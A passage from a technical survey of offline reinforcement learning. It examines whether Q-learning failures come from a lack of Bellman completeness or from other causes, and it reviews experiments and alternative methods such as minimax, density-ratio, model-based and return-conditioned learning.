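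The return-conditioned policy reached the optimum at all ten sizes, and Q-learning never did. In 47 of its 50 results, Q-learning fell exactly 1 unit short, the same as the policy that always takes action 0. The optimal return is $4u+2$ units, so this loss is 1.5% at $u=16$ and 0.16% at $u=160$. In the other three results, Q-learning lost 13% to 25%.

| Width | Enough for completeness? | Results 1 unit short | Remaining result |
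|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no | 10 of 10 | |
| $u/2$ | no | 10 of 10 | |
| $u$ | no | 9 of 10 | 126 units short at $u=144$ |
| $2u$ | not known | 9 of 10 | 32.5 units short at $u=32$ |
| $4u$ | yes | 9 of 10 | 50.5 units short at $u=96$ |

The second column of the table follows from the earlier bounds, adjusted for the simulation's network, which takes only the state as input and has a separate output for each action. The lower bound of $u+2$ neurons still applies because it counts bends under action 0 alone. The construction that switches neurons on one after another now needs only one neuron per state, since each output has its own weights. A width of $3u+3$ is therefore enough to represent every function of the state-action pairs, and $4u$ is larger than that at every size tested. Q-learning still failed with the widest networks even though they were Bellman complete, so something other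 than missing capacity must have caused those failures.

The number of updates is one possible explanation. Training lasted 300 epochs, and the target network changed every 10 epochs, which allows about 30 Bellman updates. To act optimally in state $u+1$, the agent must prefer a long walk worth $2u+0.5$ units to an immediate exit worth $2u$. A table of values that starts at zero needs $2u+1$ exact updates to produce this preference, because the walk takes that many steps. That is 33 updates at $u=16$ and 321 at $u=160$, so training was too short at every size tested, even if every update had been exact.

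However, the small number of updates explains only half of the usual 1-unit shortfall. After 30 exact updates, the table's greedy policy is half a unit short of the optimum. When $u$ is even, as it was in every test, an agent can lose exactly 1 unit only by exiting from state $u+1$ and then taking action 0 in state $3u+1$, where action 1 would have earned the last half unit. A single exact update is enough to get that second choice right.

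The mix of data may explain the other half. Action 0 in state $3u+1$ is one of the rare mistakes in the dataset and makes up one transition in $36(u+1)^2$, or about one in 10,000 at $u=16$ and one in 930,000 at $u=160$. An error of half a unit there therefore hardly changes the training loss. A better test of capacity would use more than $2u+1$ updates, weight all state-action pairs equally and compare widths below $u+2$ with widths above $3u+3$.

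### Wider networks on Point Maze

Zhou and colleagues also compared widths on Point Maze, a simulated task where an agent steers a ball through a maze to a goal. The closer the ball is to the goal, the higher the reward at each step. The dataset contains two kinds of episodes, one of which follows the best route. For Q-learning, they used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed for fixed datasets and lowers the predicted values of actions missing from the data. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

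| Neurons per hidden layer | Return-conditioned policy | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.6 | 11.5 |
| 128 | 97.8 | 11.7 |
| 256 | 93.3 | 14.7 |
| 512 | 113 | 37.8 |
| 1,024 | 105 | 23 |

The best episode in the data has a return of 137.9. CQL improved as the network grew to 512 neurons, then got worse at larger sizes. Its best result was well below the return-conditioned policy's worst. The paper attributes this to a lack of Bellman completeness, even in the large networks.

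The comparison doesn't isolate that cause. When the data contains the best route, a return-conditioned policy can do well by copying it. CQL also has to estimate the values of actions, including some that aren't in the data, and the two kinds of episodes in the data cover little of the maze. Its penalty on actions missing from the data could also be too strong or too weak. Any of these problems could keep CQL's returns low at every network width.

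In a further test, no episode in the data followed the best route from start to finish, so the agent had to combine the first part of one route with the last part of another. CQL's average return was 34.8 with 256 neurons per layer, 52.4 with 512, 43.7 with 1,024 and 44.2 with 2,048. The best recorded episode had a return of 71.8. At 256 neurons, the standard deviation across the four runs was 24.9, which is larger than the difference in average return between any two widths. The results don't show a clear effect of width.

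Neither Point Maze test measured completeness. That would require computing the Bellman updates of functions the network can produce and checking how closely the same architecture can fit them.

### Exact updates in small environments

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) came closer to such a measurement in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They chose eight environments small enough to compute $Q^*$ exactly, including grid worlds, a simplified pendulum and a random graph. They ran fitted Q-iteration with the exact Bellman update at every state-action pair, all weighted equally. This removes sampling noise and gaps in the data, so the remaining errors come from the network and its training.

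For networks with two hidden layers of various widths, they measured two distances from $Q^*$:

- the distance to the function that fitted Q-iteration ended with;
- the distance to the function the same network learned when trained directly on $Q^*$.

The second distance measures how well the network can represent $Q^*$. If the first distance is larger, the extra error comes from training on the network's own predictions. The paper describes this difference as roughly the inherent Bellman error.

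Small networks ended up much farther from $Q^*$ than their own best fit to it, and they earned low returns. Larger networks got closer to $Q^*$ and earned more. Justin Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the network must represent every function on the way to $Q^*$, not just the last one, a point they credit to a 1996 work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. This is the clearest experimental support for the capacity argument, because the small networks did worse than their best fit even with perfect data.

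The measured difference matches the inherent Bellman error only loosely, because the experiment follows only one sequence of functions. In the earlier example with states X, Y and Z, fitted Q-iteration reaches $Q^*$ exactly even though the class is incomplete, so the measured difference would be zero. Small networks can also be harder to train, in which case some of the difference is optimization error.

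Training diverged outright, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, in only 0.9% of the experiments. Small networks usually converged to a poor value function.

The study then brought back the other sources of error one at a time. With sampled data, the networks overfitted, but larger ones still performed better because the small networks' approximation errors did more harm than overfitting. Changing the targets more slowly helped the two smallest networks (4 and 16 neurons per layer) slightly, while larger ones generally did best with full updates. Training on a broad mix of state-action pairs helped at every size. Larger networks also did best when the researchers trained SAC on simulated robots.

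### Larger critics in robot simulations

Methods for continuous actions, such as SAC, usually train an actor network, which chooses the action, and a critic, which is the Q-network. Making the critic larger often used to make the agent perform worse. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists overfitting, unstable optimization and loss of plasticity as common explanations. A network loses plasticity when long training on changing targets makes it less able to fit new ones.

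Enlarging the critic can severely reduce performance. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tested running tasks with a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid, critics with 33 million and 139 million weights performed far worse in most architectures than the default critic with about 3 million. Performance collapsed most in networks without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The most reliable remedy was to keep only some of the connections between neurons and change which ones during training.

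Enlarging a network can break completeness but can't remove $Q^*$ from the functions it can represent, so these failures could in principle come from incompleteness. But changes to training or architecture can make extra size useful. *TQL* (2026) tested critics with 0.4 to 26 million weights on fixed datasets and found that earlier methods gained little from larger critics. Its own critic is a transformer, a network that uses attention to select which parts of the input to combine. In large critics, the attention tended to collapse onto a few parts of the input. When the training method prevented this, performance rose by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), adding residual connections to a standard critic raised performance by more than 10 percentage points.

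With a stable architecture, larger critics do help. Preston Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, trained critics with 256 to 4,096 neurons per layer on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench. They used two methods based on SAC whose critics have residual connections and regularization. The amount of data $D$ needed to reach a given return followed the formula

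$$D \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $\sigma$ is the number of training steps per recorded transition, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to each task. A larger model reduces the last term, but the agent still needs the data in the other two.

The paper also measured the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between the critic's prediction and its training target. On a humanoid crawling task, wider critics had a lower TD error both on the training data and on transitions held back for testing. With 256 or 512 neurons per layer, training on larger batches lowered the error on the training data but often raised it on the held-back data. Large critics could use much larger batches before their error on the held-back data rose.

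### Are the targets too complicated for a small critic?

A small critic could do badly because it can't represent its targets, or because the targets are bad, since they come from a small critic's predictions. Preston Fu and colleagues separated these explanations by training a second, passive critic alongside the main one. The passive critic learns to predict the main critic's targets but has no influence on them, so changing its width doesn't change the targets.

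| Main critic, which produces the targets | Passive critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 512 neurons per layer | 2,048 | slightly better fit than a smaller passive critic, but the error on held-back data fell slowly or even rose |
| 2,048 | 512 or 1,024 | good fit, and the error on held-back data fell |

The source of the targets mattered more than the width of the network fitting them. A critic with 512 neurons per layer could fit a larger critic's targets quite well, so it was large enough for the targets that arise when training goes well. But it did worse when it was trained on targets it produced itself.

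Preston Fu and colleagues still see limited capacity as the underlying cause. They argue that a small critic can't change its prediction for one state-action pair without also changing its predictions for others. Fitting the current targets then makes predictions elsewhere worse, and the next targets are computed from those predictions. LinearQ has a similar feedback effect, because the zigzag in each target grows with the errors of the current function at the last two states. In both cases, a small network may be able to represent the sequence of functions that leads to $Q^*$ but fail to stay close to that sequence.

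The passive critic only has to fit the targets that occur in one training run, whereas a complete class must contain the Bellman backup of every function in the class. The result therefore doesn't measure inherent Bellman error.

Larger critics can also help for reasons unrelated to Bellman updates. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested how well agents combine parts of different recorded routes and found that larger critics did better, including with Monte Carlo methods. Bellman completeness is irrelevant to Monte Carlo methods because they learn from the outcomes of complete episodes instead of from their own predictions. An improvement with size is therefore weak evidence that the smaller network was not Bellman complete.

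If an experiment uses one batch size for every network width, a poor batch size can look like a lack of capacity. With eight training steps per transition, the best batch size for the largest critics was about 40 times the best one for the smallest. A batch 8 to 16 times too small raised the amount of data needed by about half.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* that taking more training steps per transition reduces the data needed by a predictable amount, provided that the batch size and learning rate are reduced to match. They kept the model size constant, so the paper doesn't test whether larger critics help.

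### Errors that build up over long horizons

A low TD error means that the critic's predictions are close to its targets, but the targets can be wrong. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a task called a combination lock. The lock has $H$ states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action in every state.

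They compared ordinary deep Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step targets. An $n$-step target adds up the next $n$ recorded rewards and uses the network's own prediction only for what follows:

$$y = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} f(s_n,a')$$

The data was chosen so that both versions had the same $Q^*$, but they differed in how often one prediction depends on another. With $H=4{,}096$, information from the end of the lock reaches the start after about 4,096 one-step updates or 64 longer ones. If each update can add an error of up to $e$ and there is no discounting, the total error can reach about $4{,}096e$ with one-step updates and $64e$ with the longer ones.

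In locks with 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step and 64-step versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's predictions were much further from $Q^*$. Its errors grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower changes to the target network helped it little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with a network of the default size.

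This doesn't rule out incompleteness, because a long horizon multiplies errors from any source, as in the earlier performance bound. Some of the errors that accumulate in the lock could be small representation errors, and a 64-step method has fewer intermediate functions to represent. But if limited network capacity were the main source of error, larger networks should have reduced the errors substantially.

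Park and colleagues found the same pattern on four much harder tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Their datasets had up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual number. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and every method failed completely on the cubes.

They then enlarged the networks of one method, SAC with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, up to 35-fold, to 591 million weights. This helped on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell, and the cube task remained unsolved. Transformers, ten critics instead of two, different learning rates and five times as much training didn't solve the problem either. Replacing the one-step targets with $n$-step targets, with the networks and everything else unchanged, substantially improved performance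 on many of the tasks.

Poor coverage is a less likely explanation here than on Point Maze. The standard methods did well on versions with two cubes or with fewer buttons, using data from the same scripted policy. Eight cubes have far more possible arrangements than two, so this result alone doesn't show that the larger datasets cover enough. But a method that shortens the horizon for both the critic and the policy made progress on all four tasks with the same data.

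Some of the difficulty lies outside the Q-function, because even a perfect Q-function doesn't help if the policy network can't learn the actions with the highest Q-values. On the cube task, methods generally had no success unless they split the policy into two levels, one choosing intermediate goals and the other choosing actions to reach them.

Longer targets include rewards from the actions in the data, so they are biased if those actions are poor. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can even remove the information needed to identify the optimal policy.

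### Telling missing capacity from other causes

These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them separately.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing capacity | With exact targets and thorough training, the error stays high at one width and falls at a larger one |
| Poor optimization | A network of the same size fits the same target after longer or better training |
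| Loss of plasticity | A newly initialized network fits a target that an identical but heavily trained network can't |
| Long horizon | Each update fits well, but the distance to $Q^*$ grows with the number of steps to the end |
| Poor coverage | Predictions are accurate on recorded state-action pairs and wrong elsewhere, and broader data helps at the same width |
| Too few updates | A table with exact updates also fails after the same number of rounds |

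The experiment with exact updates in small environments comes closest to the test in the first row, and it is evidence that capacity matters in small networks. On the combination lock and the large robot tasks, the evidence favors long horizons as the cause. In the largest critics, optimization is the more likely problem, because changes to training or architecture restored the benefit of size. Several causes can be present at once, and fixing one may hide another. For example, a broader dataset can improve returns even if the network still can't represent its targets.

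Testing completeness itself would be harder, because the condition must hold for every function the network can produce. Researchers could try many settings of the weights, compute the exact Bellman update of each resulting function and train a new network of the same size to fit it. But a poor fit could result from failed optimization, and a random sample of weights could miss the worst functions. In LinearQ, counting bends avoids both problems because it gives a minimum width for representing the reward function without training a network.

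## Methods that do without Bellman completeness

Fitted Q-iteration relies on completeness because each round uses a function class to fit the Bellman updates of functions in that same class. Other methods fit the updates with a second class, choose between candidate functions in another way, or don't learn a Q-function at all. Each has its own requirements for the networks and the data.

| Method | What the networks must represent | What the data must cover | Main cost |
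|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax objective | Q* in one class, the updates of that class in another | every policy | a larger second network and a nested optimization |
| Pairwise tournament | Q* | every possible next state | much more data, and a comparison of every pair of functions |
| Density ratios | a value function, and how much more often a good policy visits each state-action pair than the data does | one good policy | the ratio can be hard to represent |
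| Learned model | the rewards and transitions | every policy | the model must include details that don't affect the reward |
| Return-conditioned learning | the policy | complete episodes of good behaviour | cannot join parts of different episodes |
| Return-conditioned learning on simulated episodes | a model, the policy behind the data and the final policy | the parts of a good episode | needs an accurate model and lucky simulations |

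### A separate class for the updates

Instead of fitting one update after another, an algorithm can search directly for a function that equals its own update. Let $L(g;f)$ be the average over the data of

$$\big(g(s,a) - r - \gamma\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big)^2$$

This is the loss of $g$ on the targets computed from $f$. Setting $g=f$ measures how far $f$ is from its own targets, so minimising $L(f;f)$ looks like the right approach. But Chen and Jiang show that with unlimited data

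$$L(f;f) = \|f-Bf\|_\mu^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalises functions whose value varies between possible next states, even if they are correct.

For example, suppose state S gives no reward and leads with equal probability to X, which gives a reward of 1, or Y, which gives 0. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. The correct values of S, X and Y are 1/2, 1 and 0. With these values, the squared error is zero in X and Y but 1/4 in S, because the next value is always 1/2 away from the prediction. The values 1/2, 5/6 and 1/6 have squared errors of 1/9, 1/36 and 1/36, which add up to only 1/6. With equal data from the three states, even a table trained on this loss learns the wrong values, however much data it has.

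The unwanted term is the smallest loss that any prediction of the same targets could achieve. Chen and Jiang therefore estimate it with a helper class $G$ and subtract it:

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{g\in G}\ \big[L(f;f) - L(g;f)\big]$$

If $G$ contains $Bf$, the best choice of $g$ is $Bf$, so the variance cancels and only $\|f-Bf\|_\mu^2$ remains. In the example, the best helper for the wrong values predicts 1/2, 1 and 0 and has a loss of 1/9. The difference is $1/6 - 1/9 = 1/18$ for the wrong values and zero for the correct ones.

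The class $F$ now needs to contain only $Q^*$, and $G$ must contain the updates of functions in $F$. The data requirement is the same as for fitted Q-iteration under completeness, except that $\ln|F|$ becomes $\ln|F|+\ln|G|$.

This can save a lot of capacity, because $G$ doesn't have to contain the updates of its own functions. In LinearQ, let $F$ be the class of two-neuron networks. The best value over actions of such a network has only a few bends, so the only complicated part of its update is the zigzag at the exits. A helper with one hidden layer still needs about one neuron per zigzag state. But if its input includes whether the state is odd or even, a fixed number of neurons is enough for every $u$, although the same input was not enough with a single class.

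In deterministic environments the variance is zero, so the helper is unnecessary. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that realizability and good coverage are then enough. LinearQ meets these conditions. Any function with zero squared error on its dataset equals $Q^*$ plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change the greedy policy. A two-neuron Q-network can therefore solve LinearQ if training finds the right weights.

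The same loss also solves the two-state example in which fitted Q-iteration diverges. The squared error there is proportional to

$$(\theta-2\gamma\theta)^2 + (2\theta-2\gamma\theta)^2$$

which is smallest at $\theta=0$ for every $\gamma$.

The minimax objective is hard to minimize because, with random transitions, each candidate $f$ has its own inner regression problem. Zanette describes the minimax method as more robust than fitted Q-iteration but harder to optimize numerically. The two methods are closely related. Chen and Jiang prove that if $G=F$ and fitted Q-iteration settles on a function, that function solves the minimax problem. If the minimum of the objective is above zero, fitted Q-iteration never settles.

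### Containing Q* is not enough when transitions are random

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and good coverage are not enough, and showed why this would be hard to prove. A proof would need a large set of possible environments, because a learner could treat a small set as candidate models and find the right one with little data. It would also need a large state space. If the state space were small, even a learner that sees states only through the values that the candidate functions assign to them could group states with identical values and solve the resulting small problem.

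Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture with a construction that has many states, an enormous number of possible environments and only two candidate Q-functions. From the start state, action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward at every step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states. A planted state leads with probability $\alpha$ to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to Y, which gives none.

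There are also unplanted states, which no policy can reach. They lead to a state Z with probability $\beta$ and to Y otherwise. The reward at Z is $\alpha/\beta$, so planted and unplanted states have the same value. Only the first action matters, and the right choice depends on $\alpha$.

The environments come in two families. The values in the table are in units of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
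|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X ($\alpha$) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z ($\beta$) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall share leading to X, Z and Y | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The data includes planted and unplanted states in proportion to their numbers, but no transitions that start in Z, because the reward there would reveal the family. The overall shares of transitions leading to X, Z and Y are the same in both families. To estimate $\alpha$, the learner must know which states are planted, but a small dataset from a large state space rarely contains the same state twice.

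Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the maximum return in some of these environments. The coverage ratio is at most 16, and the two-function class contains the Q-function of every policy. The cube root is 100 for a million states, but the number of possible Atari images has about 70,800 digits, and its cube root has about 23,600 digits.

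Completeness would rule out such a small class. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the Q-functions of the two families. In an environment from family 1, the update of $f_2$ assigns 1/4 to planted states and 3/4 to unplanted states, in units of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A complete class must contain this function, which identifies the planted states. To be complete for every possible planted set, the class needs a different function for each. $\ln|F|$ and the data requirement then grow in proportion to the number of states.

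The same calculation shows how fitted Q-iteration fails. Half of the intermediate states are planted, so the average target is 1/2, which $f_2$ predicts for all of them. Even with unlimited data, if fitted Q-iteration can choose only between $f_1$ and $f_2$ and starts at $f_2$, it stays there and chooses the wrong first action.

The problem would be easy without the data from unplanted states, since every recorded transition out of an intermediate state would then help to estimate $\alpha$. Foster and colleagues call the presence of this data over-coverage. They prove a similar result for data that comes from running policies in the environment, so over-coverage isn't the only obstacle. With such data, any algorithm still needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of states or exponential in either the coverage ratio or the horizon.

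### Comparing candidates in pairs

Positive results need an extra condition. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) assumes stronger data coverage. Its method builds on the fact, illustrated earlier with states X, Y and Z, that fitted Q-iteration on grouped states converges to $Q^*$ if the groups can represent it, even without completeness.

An arbitrary function class has no such groups, so the method creates them for two functions at a time. To test $f$ against $f'$:

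1. Round the values of both functions to a grid.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under $f$ and also under $f'$.
3. Compute the targets from $f$, average them within each group and measure how far $f$ is from these averages.

The method tests every function against every other and picks the one whose largest distance is smallest. $Q^*$ passes every test, apart from rounding and sampling errors, because the groups in its tests can always represent it. A function far from $Q^*$ fails at least the test against $Q^*$. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, the function with $\theta=1$ predicts 1 and 2, but both targets are 1.8. The test against $Q^*$ puts the two states in separate groups, and the root-mean-square distance is about 0.58.

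The data must satisfy $P(s'\mid s,a) \le C_S\,\mu(s')$ for every possible transition, including those from states that no policy reaches. Foster and colleagues' construction violates this condition because unplanted states lead to Z and no transition in the data starts from Z. Deterministic environments require a large $C_S$ because each next state has probability 1, which makes $C_S$ at least the number of different next states. In LinearQ, that number is $3u+2$.

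The number of samples is of order

$$\frac{C^2\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ is $C_S$ times a similar constant for actions. Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for fitted Q-iteration under completeness. Comparing all pairs is also impractical for a network, since even nine 32-bit weights allow up to $2^{288}$ functions. Xie and Jiang suggest using the method to choose between a few Q-functions that other algorithms have already trained.

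### Measuring incompleteness instead of forbidding it

Zanette keeps the ordinary coverage condition but limits how incomplete the class can be, as measured by the coefficient $\beta$ introduced earlier. For predicting a policy's return with the minimax method, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In Foster and colleagues' construction, $f_2$ is its own best fit in family 1, so the class captures none of the Bellman error, $\beta=1$, and the bound is infinite. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, $\beta$ is about 0.976 at $\gamma=0.9$. This makes the bound 42 times as large as under completeness. Fitted Q-iteration diverges here, but the bound still falls to zero as the data grows. At $\gamma=5/6$, fitted Q-iteration leaves every weight unchanged, so $\beta=1$ and the minimax method can't distinguish the correct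 weight from the others.

Zanette's result doesn't guarantee that an efficient algorithm can find the solution.

### Learning how often a good policy visits each state

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, relax both completeness and the demand that the data cover every policy. Alongside a value function $v(s)$, they learn a density ratio $w(s,a)$, which is the frequency of a state-action pair under the learned policy divided by its frequency in the data. Their algorithm solves

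$$\max_{w}\min_{v}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s))\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(w(s,a))]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $h$ is a penalty such as $w^2/2$. The minimisation over $v$ makes the frequencies consistent, so that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The next value $v(s')$ is not squared, so noise in the transitions averages out and the method needs no class to represent the updates. To get a policy, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action in the data by $w$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

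The penalty prevents a failure that more data can't fix. Suppose the two actions in the first state are equally good, but one of them leads to a state whose actions the data doesn't cover. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose that action and then have no data for choosing the next one. The penalty makes the best ratio unique, but the classes must then contain the value function and ratio of the penalised problem.

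In LinearQ with equal data on every state-action pair, the ratio for the optimal policy is 2 for the best action and 0 for the other. A few neurons can represent this ratio for every $u$. In Foster and colleagues' construction, when action 2 is optimal, the ratio is positive on planted states and zero on unplanted ones. A class that can represent this ratio for every planted set must therefore be enormous, so the lower bound still applies.

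The number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ to match the best policy under the penalty and as $1/\varepsilon^6$ to match the true optimum, but the data has to cover only good behaviour. Liu and colleagues list the large gap between action values, discussed earlier, as an alternative to the penalty.

### Results from 2025 and 2026 on evaluating policies

Recent work has made progress on the easier task of predicting the return of a fixed policy. One possible condition is that the function class contains every policy's Q-function. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that for linear classes, neither this condition nor completeness implies the other.

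Foster and colleagues' lower bound holds even when the class contains all these Q-functions, but it assumes that the data consists of separate transitions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that for linear classes with good coverage, data from whole episodes is enough. The proof uses a small change to the environment that turns it into a linear MDP, where completeness holds automatically.

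*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) instead reweights the regression data according to how often the policy visits each state. The two-state example shows why this can help. The policy spends almost all its time in state 2, and with data only from that state, the learned weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives guarantees for correcting existing value estimates without assuming completeness. It also gives two bounds for refining the estimates further. The bound based on observed returns doesn't need completeness, but the bound based on the estimator's own predictions still includes an inherent Bellman error.

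### Learning a model of the environment

A model predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action. Unlike Q-learning targets, the reward and next state are fixed in the data, so learning a model is ordinary supervised learning.

Chen and Jiang prove that it is enough for a class $M$ of candidate models to contain the true one. Their proof turns the problem into a value-based one:

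1. Compute the optimal Q-function of every candidate model and let $F$ be the set of these functions. It contains the true $Q^*$.
2. Update every function in $F$ using the rewards and transitions of every candidate model, and let $G$ be the set of results. It contains the true update of every function in $F$.
3. Apply the minimax method to $F$ and $G$.

$F$ has at most $|M|$ functions and $G$ at most $|M|^2$. The total $\ln|F|+\ln|G|$ is therefore at most $3\ln|M|$, and the number of samples is of order

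$$\frac{C\,\ln(|M|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Jiang and Xie describe how to build a single, nearly complete function class for evaluating a policy. They start from any class and add the Bellman updates of all its functions under every model in a candidate set $M$, repeating this about as many times as there are steps in the horizon. Each repetition adds only about $\ln|M|$ to the logarithm of the class size.

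Both arguments concern the amount of data. Applying them to all the models a neural network can represent would take far too much computation. Planning can also be hard even when the model is simple, as in the 3-SAT environment.

A model also isn't always smaller than a complete Q-network. In LinearQ it must predict the rewards, so with one hidden layer and the state number as input it needs at least $u+2$ neurons, the same lower bound as for completeness. Extra layers or an odd-even input remove the need for most of these neurons, because the model doesn't have to represent the updates of other functions. In Foster and colleagues' construction, the model must include which states are planted, so $\ln|M|$ grows with the number of states. A full model must also predict details that don't affect the reward, such as the moving leaves in the earlier robot example.

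### Learning actions from returns

Return-conditioned supervised learning, the method behind the 16-neuron policy for LinearQ, uses neither Bellman updates nor a model of the environment. Zhou and colleagues train the network by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the recorded actions. These targets never change, and the network needs to represent only the policy. But the data must include episodes that are optimal or nearly optimal from start to finish, because the method can't combine the good parts of different episodes.

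A two-step example shows the problem. In each step, action 1 pays 0 and action 2 pays 1, and the next state is the same either way. The data has two episodes:

| Episode | First action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Taking action 2 twice would give a return of 2, and the data contains both actions in both states, so tabular Q-learning solves this easily. But both first actions appear equally often in the data, each with a return of 1, so a return-conditioned policy trained on it has no basis for preferring action 2 when conditioned on a return of 2. If the policy chooses the first action at random, its expected return is at most 1.5.

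This argument assumes that the network, when given a return absent from its training data, mixes the actions from similar examples. Zhou and colleagues also prove a result without that assumption, for policies that use only the current state and target return. They construct two environments, each with one state and two actions, left and right. In the shortest, two-step version of environment 1, right gives a reward of 1 in the first step and left gives a reward of 1 in the second. In environment 2, left gives a reward of 1 in both steps. All other rewards are 0.

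| Environment | Actions | Rewards | Training example, step 1 | Training example, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0, 1 | return 1, left | return 1, left |
| 1 | right, right | 1, 0 | return 1, right | return 0, right |
| 2 | left, right | 1, 0 | return 1, left | return 0, right |
| 2 | right, left | 0, 1 | return 1, right | return 1, left |

The two environments produce the same training examples, but the best first action is right in one and left in the other. Any such algorithm therefore falls at least half a point short of the optimal return of 2 in one of them. The individual rewards would be enough to identify the best first action, but the training examples contain only their sums.

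Random transitions cause a different problem, because a high return may come from luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every recorded episode with a return of 1 used the risky action, so a policy with a target return of 1 chooses that action and gets 0.1 on average. A target of 0.5 would fix this example, but choosing it requires knowing the best achievable average. Zhou and colleagues prove the advantage over Q-learning only for a deterministic environment and refer to the 2022 paper *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba) for the random case.

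### Joining episodes with a learned model

Zhou and colleagues' own method, model-based return-conditioned supervised learning (MBRCSL), uses simulation to create the episodes missing from the data:

1. Train a model of the environment, and train a behaviour policy that imitates how the data chooses actions in each state.
2. Run the behaviour policy in the model from recorded starting states.
3. Keep the simulated episodes whose predicted return is higher than that of any recorded episode.
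4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the episodes kept.

In the two-step example, the behaviour policy takes each action half the time in both states. A quarter of the simulated episodes therefore take action 2 twice, and step 3 keeps only these. The method never has to fit a Bellman update, but it depends on chance to join the right parts. With 20 such choices in a row, only about one simulated episode in a million would take action 2 every time. The final policy can still improve on the data by learning from imperfect episodes.

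The main test is the second Point Maze task described earlier, where the best recorded return is 71.8. Half of the recorded episodes reach the goal by a detour, and half cover only the first part of the best route. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four training runs.

| Method | How it works | Return |
|---|---|---|
| MBRCSL | return-conditioned policy trained on simulated episodes | 91.5 ± 7.1 |
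| MOPO | Q-learning with short simulations from a learned model | 77.9 ± 41.9 |
| Decision Transformer | return-conditioned transformer | 57.2 ± 4.1 |
| COMBO | CQL combined with a learned model | 56.6 ± 50.1 |
| %BC | imitation of the best 10% of episodes | 54.0 ± 9.2 |
| CQL | Q-learning with low values for unrecorded actions | 34.8 ± 24.9 |
| MOReL | planning in a pessimistic learned model | 26.4 ± 28.1 |

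MBRCSL clearly outperforms the two methods that only imitate recorded actions, and its average return is well above the best recorded return. The comparison with MOPO is much less certain. Their averages differ by 13.6, but the standard error of that difference is about 21 because each method had four runs and the results varied widely.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning methods did badly because of incompleteness. A second experiment tests this more directly by training different methods on the same simulated episodes. CQL's return rose to 49.0 ± 24.1, still far below MBRCSL's 91.5. Plain imitation, which uses neither returns nor Bellman updates, reached 83.0 ± 7.5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from generating and selecting good episodes. CQL's low return is consistent with incompleteness but, as before, doesn't show that incompleteness caused it.

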